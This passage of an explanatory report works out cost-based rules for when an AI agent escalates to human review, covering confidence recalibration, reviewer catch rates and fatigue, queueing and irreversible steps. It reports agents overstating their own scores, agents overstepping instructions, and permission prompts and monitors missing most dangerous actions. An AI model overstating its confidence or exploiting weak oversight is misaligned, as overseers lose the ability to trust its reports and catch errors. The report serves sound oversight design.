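An agent's stated confidence is also a reading, so the engineer should first correct any known bias in it. If a thermometer always reads three degrees high, the user subtracts three. JCGM 106 assumes that the engineer has made such corrections before setting any guard band.

Suppose that when the customer-service agent states 0.95, it is right 80% of the time. The company should then use 0.80 as p. If it used 0.95, the expected loss from acting on a refund would seem to be 0.05 × $40, or $2, and the agent would go ahead. The real expected loss is 0.20 × $40, or $8, which is twice the cost of a review. For a takeover, the real expected loss is $400 instead of $100.

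This also accounts for the selection effect in the mathematical study, because the 80% comes from all the cases in which the agent stated 0.95, including those where the score was high by luck.

Adding a guard band to the agent's corrected confidence would count the same caution twice, because recalibration has already turned the uncertainty into a probability and the formula τ = 1 − c_r/c_e has already accounted for the losses. The engineer needs a guard band because a voltage is not a probability, and the band turns the meter's uncertainty and the two losses into a limit on the reading.

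Suppose the company recalibrates and then raises the refund threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 to be safe. A refund with a corrected p of 0.92 has an expected loss of $3.20, but the company now pays $4 to review it. A threshold of 0.95 would be right if a wrong refund cost $80 rather than $40. If managers think $40 leaves out some of the harm, they should raise the error loss instead, where other people can see the change and question it.

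Uncertainty about the corrected figure doesn't justify a band either, as long as the figure is a fair average. If the true value behind 0.92 is equally likely to be 0.88 or 0.96, the expected loss is the average of $4.80 and $1.60, which is still $3.20. A margin makes sense as a stopgap when a company knows that its agent's scores are too high but doesn't yet have the data to correct them.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

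To recalibrate, a company needs labeled cases, meaning past cases with the agent's stated confidence, its proposed action and the right answer. They have to include cases the agent would have handled alone, which usually means checking a random sample of them. The company groups the cases by stated confidence, works out how often the agent was wrong in each group, and multiplies that rate by the error loss. Here are 1,000 invented refund cases, with a $40 error loss and a $4 review:

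| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Expected loss of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98–100% | 400 | 392 (98%) | $0.80 | Act |
| 96–97% | 300 | 276 (92%) | $3.20 | Act |
| 90–95% | 200 | 160 (80%) | $8.00 | Escalate |
| Below 90% | 100 | 55 (55%) | $18.00 | Escalate |

The agent should act only when its stated confidence is 96% or higher. If the company applied the 0.90 threshold to the uncorrected scores, it would review 100 cases and let 72 errors through, at a total cost of $3,280. With a 96% cutoff, the company would review 300 cases and let 32 errors through, for $2,480.

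The agent should not act on takeovers, assuming it is no more accurate on them than the same table shows. Even the top group is wrong 2% of the time, which would cost an average of $40 per takeover.

The estimates don't need to be very precise near the break-even point. With 24 errors in 300 cases, the true error rate in the second group could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 11%. If it is 11%, acting costs $4.40 per case and escalating costs $4, so the company loses only 40 cents each time the agent acts instead of escalating.

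Each group needs plenty of cases. With fewer, a company can fit a smooth curve such as Platt's, but it should test the curve on cases it didn't use for fitting. Either way, each type of case should have its own correction if there is enough data, because GPT-5-mini's errors on loans and toxic comments would cancel out in a combined table.

### How much data a high threshold needs

The figure of about 1,500 takeover cases without an error comes from a short calculation. If the agent's true error rate were exactly the break-even 0.2%, the chance of n correct actions in a row would be 0.998ⁿ. The company can be 95% confident that the rate is lower once that chance has fallen to 5%:

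0.998ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05/ln 0.998 ≈ 1,497

If one error turns up, the number of cases needed rises to about 2,370. The number of error-free cases needed is roughly three times the error loss divided by the review cost, so reviewing them costs about three times the loss from a single error, or $6,000 for takeovers.

Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) extend JCGM 106 to this situation. They treat the error rate of a whole process as the value to be measured and the number of errors in a sample as the reading, so the test has its own consumer's risk and producer's risk. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing, which requires getting through 1,497 cases without an error. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% is good enough to handle takeovers alone, but it has only a 22% chance of passing.

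The demand for 95% confidence is in effect a guard band, and a company that only wants the lowest expected cost can manage with less data. Suppose that before any testing it regards every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n correct cases and no errors, its average estimate of the error rate is

1/(n + 2)

This falls below 0.2% after about 500 cases. Göb and colleagues recommend basing the starting assumption on past data where possible. A company whose earlier agents averaged an error rate of around 5% might start from there, but with a typical spread around that average, it would still need about 480 clean cases. The larger number is for a company that has to convince a regulator, an insurer or its own skeptical managers.

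The same formula keeps the agent from overreacting to a short run of successes. After 20 correct cases, the observed error rate is zero, but the formula gives an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5%. The expected loss is then $1.82 for a refund and $91 for a takeover, so the agent can act on the refund but not on the takeover.

### After a model update

A correction to an agent's confidence applies only to the model it was made for. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents predicted their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, also overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points.

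If a company subtracted 20 points to correct Opus 4.8's estimates and kept doing so after switching to Opus 5, its figures would be about 30 points too low and it would escalate a lot of good work. A switch in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the company added 10 points to correct a model whose estimates were too low, and kept doing so after switching to one whose estimates were 20 points too high, its figures would be 30 points too high.

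Some of the change may come from how the researchers asked the models to rate their work. The older models did so in the same turn as the work, and the newer ones in a separate turn. A company that rewords its question about confidence may therefore also need a new correction.

A correction based on the average error can also miss the worst failures. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both recognized that the work had gone badly and guessed scores of around 70%. The actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

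Between updates, a control chart can show whether the correction still holds. In the refund group that is right 92% of the time, 100 checked cases should contain about 8 errors, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 16. If there are more than 16, the company should recalibrate. The chart doesn't work for takeovers. If their error rate rose from 0.2% to 1%, the expected loss of acting would rise from $4 to $20 per case, but a check of 100 cases would still find no errors 37% of the time. So before a new model handles any customers, the company should run it on stored takeover cases and work out a new correction.

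## What does human review cost, and how much does it catch?

Recalibration gives a company a usable p. The escalation rule also depends on the review cost, c_r, and the reviewer's accuracy, q. Both can change with the number of cases the agent escalates, so a company can't measure them once and treat them as constants.

### The parts of a review cost

The table breaks down the $4 refund review from the running example, assuming that the reviewer's time costs the company $1 a minute and each hour the customer waits costs $1.

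| Part of the cost | What to measure | Refund review |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Time from knowing the facts to making the decision | $1.00 |
| Reconstructing the case | Time spent finding out what happened and what the action would do | $1.60 |
| Interruption | Time the reviewer needs to get back into other work | $1.00 |
| Delay | Time from escalation to decision, times the cost of an hour's wait | $0.40 |

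Case-handling software can log when a reviewer opens a case and when they decide it, which gives the combined time for the first two parts. To separate them, the company can attach a summary of the evidence to a random half of the cases and see how much faster those reviews are. It can measure the interruption by logging how long reviewers take to resume what they were doing.

Reviewers have to do a lot of work to reconstruct the context when a request leaves out what they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that coding agents' approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so the reviewer has to open it or guess what it does.

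Delay can cost more than everything else in a review combined. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. In the second half of each person's reviews, the median time from request to review was 13.5 hours. If each hour of delay cost $1, a wait that long would cost more than three times as much as the whole refund review.

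There is less evidence on interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when an automated check replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that business users of this "auto mode" complete about 25% more pull requests, but they chose it and may have been more productive anyway.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action with automated review and with rules that users write in advance. For each design, it measures the number of prompts, the total time people spend intervening, and the number of unwanted actions blocked. A company needs all three figures to judge whether a design blocks enough unwanted actions to justify the interruptions and the time.

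### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands deserve approval, someone who approves everything is right 97% of the time (q = 0.97) but catches no errors.

To measure the catch rate, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

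Having a person check the commands auto mode allowed would have added little. Of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, the testers caught only 6, or about 5%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but asks for independent verification of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the content an agent reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

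Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, also suggests that the testers' lack of a stake matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. An engineer protecting a company's database may therefore catch far more than 13.6%.

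Even experts sometimes abandon a correct judgment to agree with a wrong AI. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumor cells, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. These harmful switches made up about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it made the errors larger.

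The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A clearer case file could therefore reduce c_r and raise q.

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding old cases with known errors to the queue. These cases should resemble the live ones, and reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests.

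### What the records of code review show

Public code repositories show how often people review AI agents' work outside experiments. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61%. Other AI agents were the only reviewers for another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

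The 61% supports only limited conclusions, because a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a comment. Also, in the repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' requests received a review, compared with 65% of people's. People took part in about 30% of cases in both groups.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that among projects that merge agents' changes without review, the no-review rate was 69% for changes to tests and 25% for bug fixes. These projects seem to be deliberately focusing review where they expect errors to be more likely or more harmful, in line with the escalation rule.

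Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) finds a similar rate for finished work, with maintainers rejecting 4,274 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents (39%). A rejection isn't always a caught error, but reviewing one plan may be a better use of a person's attention than reviewing fifty commands.

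### Putting the catch rate into the rule

For a reviewer who can only approve or correct the agent's proposed action, q depends on p. Let h be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches and puts right, and suppose that the reviewer approves every right action. Then

q = p + h(1 − p)

Substituting this into the rule for a fallible reviewer, p < q − c_r/c_e, gives

p < 1 − c_r/(h × c_e)

A reviewer who catches half the errors has the same effect on the threshold as a perfect reviewer who costs twice as much.

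| Share of errors caught | Refund threshold | Takeover threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 13.6% | 0.26 | 0.985 |
| 5% | Never escalate | 0.96 |

Deming thought that a checker in a service company might find only half of the errors, the rate in the second row. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as the Anthropic testers did, the company should hardly ever escalate a refund. It should still escalate most takeovers, because preventing even one in seven $2,000 losses is worth $4 per review. If reviewers also block some correct actions, all the thresholds fall further.

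### When asking more often catches less

Raising τ makes the agent ask more often, and the extra cases are the ones where it is most likely to be right. Reviewers then see long runs of correct actions and may stop looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click through prompts quickly get there sooner.

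Suppose the drop is entirely due to fatigue, and an agent runs 300 commands in a session, of which 10 are dangerous. If the agent sends the reviewer only the 50 riskiest commands, and these include 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 17% of the 8, or about 1.4. If it sends all 300 and the dangerous commands are evenly spread, the reviewer catches 17% of those in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the rest. That totals about 0.7 dangerous commands, around half as many as before, from six times as many prompts.

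Users can also turn the prompts off, which reduces the catch rate to zero. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports it analyzed, and explains that some users choose it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

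Experienced users may keep supervising agents even when they stop approving each action. Anthropic found that newer users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This can work for reversible actions, but an interruption comes too late for a payment that has already gone out.

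The evidence from code review is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found that the approval rate for agent-written code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, because approval of human-written code did not rise over the same months. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also attract more approvals and fewer comments. Settling the question would require measuring the errors that got through.

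Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that accounts for fatigue by using the number of cases a reviewer has already handled, along with the case itself, to decide who should take the next one. In one test, the AI classified 65% of images correctly. The simulated reviewers started at 70% to 90%, improved briefly as they warmed up, and then declined toward 40% to 50%, so they were more accurate than the AI only until they tired. The system beat methods that assume constant reviewer accuracy, whatever share of the cases went to the reviewer. The fatigue curves were assumptions based on psychological research, so the experiment can't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

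### A price for scarce review time

So far, the company could buy as many reviews as it wanted at $4 each. In practice, a team can handle only so many cases a day, and each review takes a slot from another case. The value of the best alternative use of that slot, after paying for the review, is the capacity price, λ (the Greek letter lambda). The rule becomes

p < q − (c_r + λ)/c_e

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases a day and the company has 100 review slots. Reviewers make no mistakes, a review costs $4, and an error costs $40 for a refund and $2,000 for a takeover. The company ranks cases by the expected loss a review would avoid, (1 − p) × c_e.

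| Type of case | Cases per day | p | Loss avoided per review | Slots used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 20 | 0.95 | $100.00 | 20 |
| Refund | 50 | 0.60 | $16.00 | 50 |
| Refund | 100 | 0.80 | $8.00 | 30 |
| Refund | 130 | 0.88 | $4.80 | 0 |
| Refund | 700 | 0.98 | $0.80 | 0 |

Without a limit, the company would review the first 300 cases, since each review would avoid a loss larger than its $4 cost. With 100 slots, it runs out of slots partway through the refunds at 0.80. One more slot would avoid an $8 loss and cost $4, so λ is $4. The refund threshold falls from 0.90 to 1 − 8/40, or 0.80, and the takeover threshold falls from 0.998 to 0.996.

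Ranking cases by loss avoided brings the total daily cost of reviews and remaining errors to $2,144. If the company instead used its 100 slots on the cases with the lowest confidence, it would review only refunds, miss every takeover, and pay $3,984. Reviewing the 300 eligible cases in random order until the slots ran out would cost an average of $3,776.

λ also shows what extra capacity is worth. The company should pay up to $8 for one more review, for example in overtime, until it has covered the remaining 70 refunds at 0.80. After that, another slot avoids only $4.80, so λ drops to $0.80. If some reviews take longer than others, the company should rank cases by loss avoided per minute of review.

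*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) describes a similar ranking for fallible reviewers, based on the difference between the machine's loss and the person's. Ranking requires all of the day's cases at once, but customers' messages arrive one at a time. With a known λ, the agent can decide each case immediately.

The company can find λ by adjusting it as cases come in. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy subtracts a fixed penalty from each decision-maker's expected accuracy and gives the case to whoever has the highest result. They approximate the penalty by keeping a running count for each decision-maker. For a reviewer who should receive 10% of cases, the count rises by 0.9 with every case the reviewer gets and falls by 0.1 with every case that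 goes elsewhere, but never below zero. The penalty is a multiple of this count, so an overused reviewer becomes less likely to get the next case.

### DeCCaF and assigning cases to a team

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), a system designed for teams that review suspected fraud. It was an early system that combined unequal error costs with a workload limit for each reviewer.

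DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. A second model predicts whether a particular analyst would judge that application correctly. This model needs only one analyst's decision for each past case, because it learns from the whole team's records. An optimization program then assigns a batch of cases to maximize the predicted number of correct decisions while keeping each analyst within their limit. Because some errors cost more than others, Alves and colleagues gave the more expensive ones more weight when training both models.

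Researchers tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications modeled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on a fraud score. In the central setting, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. They also tried ratios five times higher and five times lower, and tested all three ratios at two rates of fraud alerts, for six scenarios.

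DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It did significantly better than a multi-expert version of Verma and Nalisnick's method in five of six scenarios. The comparison was inconclusive in the sixth, where DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, apparently because the second model couldn't predict which analysts would be right. The test gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, although software could handle far more.

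Alves and colleagues warn that a system like this may send the hardest cases to the best analysts and make their error records look worse than their colleagues'. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases. A company needs these random cases anyway to estimate each reviewer's q fairly.

DeCCaF estimates its analysts' accuracy from past records and then treats it as fixed. In later work, Wu and colleagues update the estimates as results come in, and Zhang and colleagues allow for fatigue within a session.

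### Solving for the threshold and the queue together

Even when the team has enough review slots on average, some cases have to wait because they arrive unevenly. The more cases the agent escalates, the longer the wait, so the review cost depends on the threshold it is used to set.

Suppose one reviewer can handle 100 refunds in an eight-hour day and the agent escalates *a* refunds per day. If cases arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time to a decision as 1/(100 − *a*) days. At 80 cases a day, this is 0.05 days, or 24 minutes. The $4 cost per review includes $0.40 for this delay.

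But an extra case also makes other customers wait. The total waiting time is a/(100 − a) days, and one more case increases it by about

100/(100 − a)²

At 80 cases a day this is 0.25 working days, or two hours, which costs $2. The case's own wait accounts for $0.40, and the delay to other customers accounts for the other $1.60, which serves as λ here.

The rest of the review costs $3.60, so the correct threshold is 1 − (3.60 + added waiting cost)/40. The table lists an assumed number of escalations for each threshold the company might try.

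| Threshold tried | Escalations per day | Average time to a decision | Waiting cost added by one more case | Threshold that these costs imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95 | 96 minutes | $32.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.86 | 80 | 24 minutes | $2.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 12 minutes | $0.50 | 0.90 |

Only a threshold of 0.86 is consistent with the queue it creates. A company that started at 0.90, measured the delays and recalculated would lower its threshold to 0.11. The queue would then disappear, and the next calculation would raise the threshold back to about 0.90. To avoid these swings, the company has to solve for the threshold and the delay together, or adjust the threshold in small steps.

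It can do better still by changing the threshold with the length of the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best threshold at any moment is

τ = 1 − M(b)/c_e

where b is the number of cases already waiting and M(b) is the full cost of adding another, including the future delays it causes. As the backlog grows, M(b) rises and the threshold falls. In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each step of waiting 0.03. Ignoring the queue would give a threshold of 0.75, but the best threshold is never above about 0.69, even when nobody is waiting.

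Their algorithm also has to learn how accurate the agent is at each level of confidence, and it gets this information only when an expert reviews a case. If it treated a level as reliable too early, it would stop sending those cases to experts and never get the data to correct the mistake. It therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews. On medical exam questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, a policy that treated that confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the algorithm.

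Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their threshold falls as the backlog grows only because of the longer wait. If reviewers also become less careful when the queue is long, the threshold should fall further.

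## How does the rule change when an agent acts in many steps?

An agent that pays a supplier may take twenty steps, from reading the invoice and finding the purchase order to sending the money. A threshold derived for a single decision doesn't carry over to a task like this, because small chances of error add up over the steps, the agent learns more about how likely it is to succeed as it works, and some steps can't be undone.

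### How errors compound

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the simplest case, in which every step has the same chance s of being right, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects one. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is then sⁿ. For twenty steps at 99% each,

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

An agent that is 99% sure of every step clears the refund threshold of 0.90 each time, but the chance that the whole task is right falls below 0.90 at the 11th step and below one half at the 69th. To have a 90% chance of getting all twenty steps of a task right, the agent needs about 99.5% on each one. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% delays the drop below one half from the 69th step to the 693rd.

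Real agents correct some of their errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents built on models from 2025 and found that in 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs half of its errors, its chance of success over twenty steps rises from 82% to about 90%. Splitting the work into smaller steps can also help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible steps so that an agent can concentrate on one at a time, although the method takes that division as given.

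Errors aren't independent either, because later steps build on earlier ones. The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. Every later step could correctly carry out a wrong idea, so confidence in each step can stay high even after that error.

### A belief about the whole task

Shaikh therefore bases escalation on the probability that the final answer will be right. A small language model does the work, and the reviewer is a stronger model instead of a person. The costs are κ for each step the small model takes, c_r for an escalation, and c_e for a wrong final answer. The stronger model is right with probability q.

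The small model's belief in its eventual success, b, changes with the evidence. Suppose it succeeds on 60% of tasks, so the odds of success start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If it then shows a level of uncertainty twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 and the belief falls to 0.43. If the next signal is three times as common in successful runs, the odds rise to 2.25 and the belief to 0.69. These ratios have to come from past runs with known outcomes, because a model can be wrong without showing any uncertainty.

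At step t of a task with T steps, the expected costs from here on are

escalating now: c_r + (1 − q) × c_e

finishing alone: (T − t) × κ + (1 − b) × c_e

Escalating is cheaper when

b < q − c_r/c_e + (T − t) × κ/c_e

The first two terms are the same as in the rule for a fallible reviewer. The last term is the loss from the remaining work, which the small model avoids by handing over early. Shaikh's simulation sets q to 0.9 and assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0.15 to an escalation and 0.002 to each of 40 steps. With these values, this one-step threshold falls from 0.83 at the first step to 0.75 at the last.

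### The value of waiting

The one-step threshold assumes the agent must escalate now or not at all, but an agent that continues can still escalate later, when it knows more. Suppose the customer-service agent has a belief of 0.85 that its refund decision is right. Finishing alone has an expected loss of $6, compared with $4 for a perfect review, so under the one-step rule it should escalate. But the agent could first look up the delivery record for $0.10. The record supports the agent's decision in 80% of cases where the decision is right and 20% of cases where it is wrong.

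| Delivery record | Chance | New belief | Cheaper choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the decision | 71% | 0.96 | Act | $1.69 |
| Contradicts it | 29% | 0.59 | Escalate | $4.00 |

Including the lookup, waiting costs $2.46 on average, which is $1.54 less than escalating at once. The average belief after the lookup is still 0.85, but waiting saves money because the agent can act in one case and escalate in the other. With this record available, the agent should escalate immediately only if its belief is below 0.70, compared with 0.90 under the one-step rule.

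For a longer task, Shaikh finds the best policy with a dynamic program, a calculation that starts at the end and works backward. At the last step, the agent takes the cheaper of escalating and answering. At each earlier step, the lowest expected cost is

V_t(b) = the smaller of c_r + (1 − q) × c_e and κ + the average of V_{t+1}

where the average covers everything the next step might reveal.

The best policy still uses a threshold at every step. The expected loss from escalating is the same whatever the agent's belief is. The expected loss from continuing never increases as the belief rises, because a higher belief now makes higher beliefs later more likely. The two losses therefore cross at most once, and the agent should escalate when its belief is below that point.

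The threshold can rise or fall as the agent takes more steps. Steps that add more to the loss favor escalating early, while more informative steps favor waiting. When each step adds 0.002 to the loss, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75 because there is nothing more to learn. When each step adds 0.02, the threshold is close to 1 for the first twenty steps, dips to about 0.20 near step 37, and then rises again. Shaikh claimed in an earlier draft that the threshold always rises, but retracted this after finding counterexamples.

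The model assumes that the reviewer does equally well whenever the case arrives, but a field experiment at Alibaba suggests otherwise. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied workers who supervised an AI agent in customer chats. When the agent handed over a technical problem it couldn't solve, the workers maintained service quality. When it handed over a customer who was already frustrated, they did less well and put in less effort. The experiment didn't randomize the reason for the handover, so some of the difference may come from harder cases. But if q falls while the agent gathers evidence, the dynamic program overestimates the value of waiting.

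### What a wrong belief costs

Shaikh also proves a limit on the damage from poor calibration. At the one-step threshold,

excess cost ≤ c_e × the average gap between the agent's belief and the true probability

At any other threshold the bound needs an extra term, because a small error in the belief can then lead the agent to a choice with a much higher expected loss. In Shaikh's example, the last-step threshold is 0.5 when it should be 0.75. An agent with a true chance of 0.49 and a belief of 0.51 carries on, and its expected loss is 0.26 higher than if it had escalated, although its belief is off by only 0.02. The simple bound therefore doesn't generally apply to the dynamic program, whose thresholds before the last step differ from the one-step thresholds.

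### The simulation and the coding test

The simulation used 40,000 artificial cases. The last column adds the cost of wrong answers to the cost of steps and escalations.

| Policy | Right answers | Steps and escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| One-step threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish first, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
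| Tuned constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Dynamic program | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The one-step rule did badly because its first threshold, 0.83, is above the starting belief of 0.60, so it escalated 62% of cases after a single step. The dynamic program needed no tuning but was barely better than a well-chosen constant threshold. Several policies beat the stronger model's 90% accuracy. Shaikh dismisses this as an artifact of the simulation, in which the stronger model does as well on hard cases as on easy ones. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also escalated fewer cases, 37% instead of 47%, when it should have escalated more.

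Shaikh then tested real models on 257 short programming tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted the tasks and could escalate to the 7-billion-parameter version. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%, but the larger one solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed.

Two of Shaikh's three advance predictions held. First, escalating partway through took 30% fewer generated tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) to reach 75% accuracy than finishing and then deciding. Second, the belief became better at separating successes from failures as the work went on, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. Shaikh did not test the third prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse, on real models. The test used a constant threshold, so the only evidence for the dynamic program comes from the simulation, which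 suggests that this may matter little when each step adds little to the loss.

A predictor with an AUROC of 0.76 may also be worse at judging the run than that figure suggests. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding tasks, one that an agent solves nine times in ten and another that it solves once in ten. A predictor based only on which task is being attempted has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty runs, but it can't distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task. When the paper compared attempts at the same task, early predictors had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping a run early to save computing was worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

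Knowing that a task is hard is still useful for deciding whether to escalate, since the reviewer may be better at it. But if the difficulty is visible from the start, the agent can escalate before its first step and has less to gain from waiting.

### Steps that someone can undo

So far waiting has cost only κ per step. That is reasonable while a model is writing an answer, but an agent may do damage along the way. How much depends on whether someone can undo the action and notices the error in time. If undoing it costs u and people notice a share d of errors in time, the average error loss becomes

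d × u + (1 − d) × c_e

Suppose an agent prepares supplier payments. A wrong payment costs $1,000 once the money has gone, correcting a draft or canceling a payment on hold costs $5, and a perfect review costs $4.

| Action | Errors noticed in time | Average error loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment that someone will check before it goes out | 100% | $5 | 0.20 |
| Send it after a one-day hold | 90% | $104.50 | 0.962 |
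| Send it at once | 0% | $1,000 | 0.996 |

The agent can draft almost anything without asking, but it should rarely send money without a review. The low threshold for drafting depends on the later check. Without that check, an error in the draft carries over into the payment, and the error loss is $1,000 again.

This favors a checkpoint just before the irreversible step. If the agent takes twenty preparatory steps, each with 99% accuracy, and corrects no errors, 18% of payments are wrong, for an expected loss of $182. One perfect review before sending reduces the expected total to $4.91, including corrections. Reviewing all twenty steps would cost $80.

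People often overestimate what they can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing a change exactly: the earlier state must be on record in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A private draft meets all three, but a payment sent to a supplier doesn't, because getting the money back takes the supplier's cooperation. Even a file with a saved copy can fail, since restoring the copy may erase a colleague's later work.

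Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't by itself reduce the number of reviews. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs through a gate based on their reversibility classes, which triggered 1,904 approval requests. A cruder gate based on whether an action reads or writes triggered 1,895. Like the three-tier designs, both gates left out how likely an action was to be wrong.

Designers can also make more of the work reversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes holding file changes in a buffer until someone confirms them, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests reordering work so that irreversible steps come last. The measures in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) include a cancellation window, which, like the one-day hold in the table, gives people time to notice a mistake.

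Time alone may not be enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. An agent or a tool had flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response fully removed the error. Zhao and colleagues gave a monitoring model the first part of each run, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they were beyond recovery. A company should therefore measure d before relying on it.

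Whoever decides at a checkpoint also needs to see the right information. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that make bookings in a browser by asking them, on the final review page, whether to submit. The question reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points and legitimate ones by less than 3 points. The reduction in harmful bookings was 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the review page, but almost zero when the agent had read it several steps earlier in an email. The payment checkpoint should therefore show the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's usual bank details next to the draft, which should also help a human reviewer.

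### The step, the plan or the result

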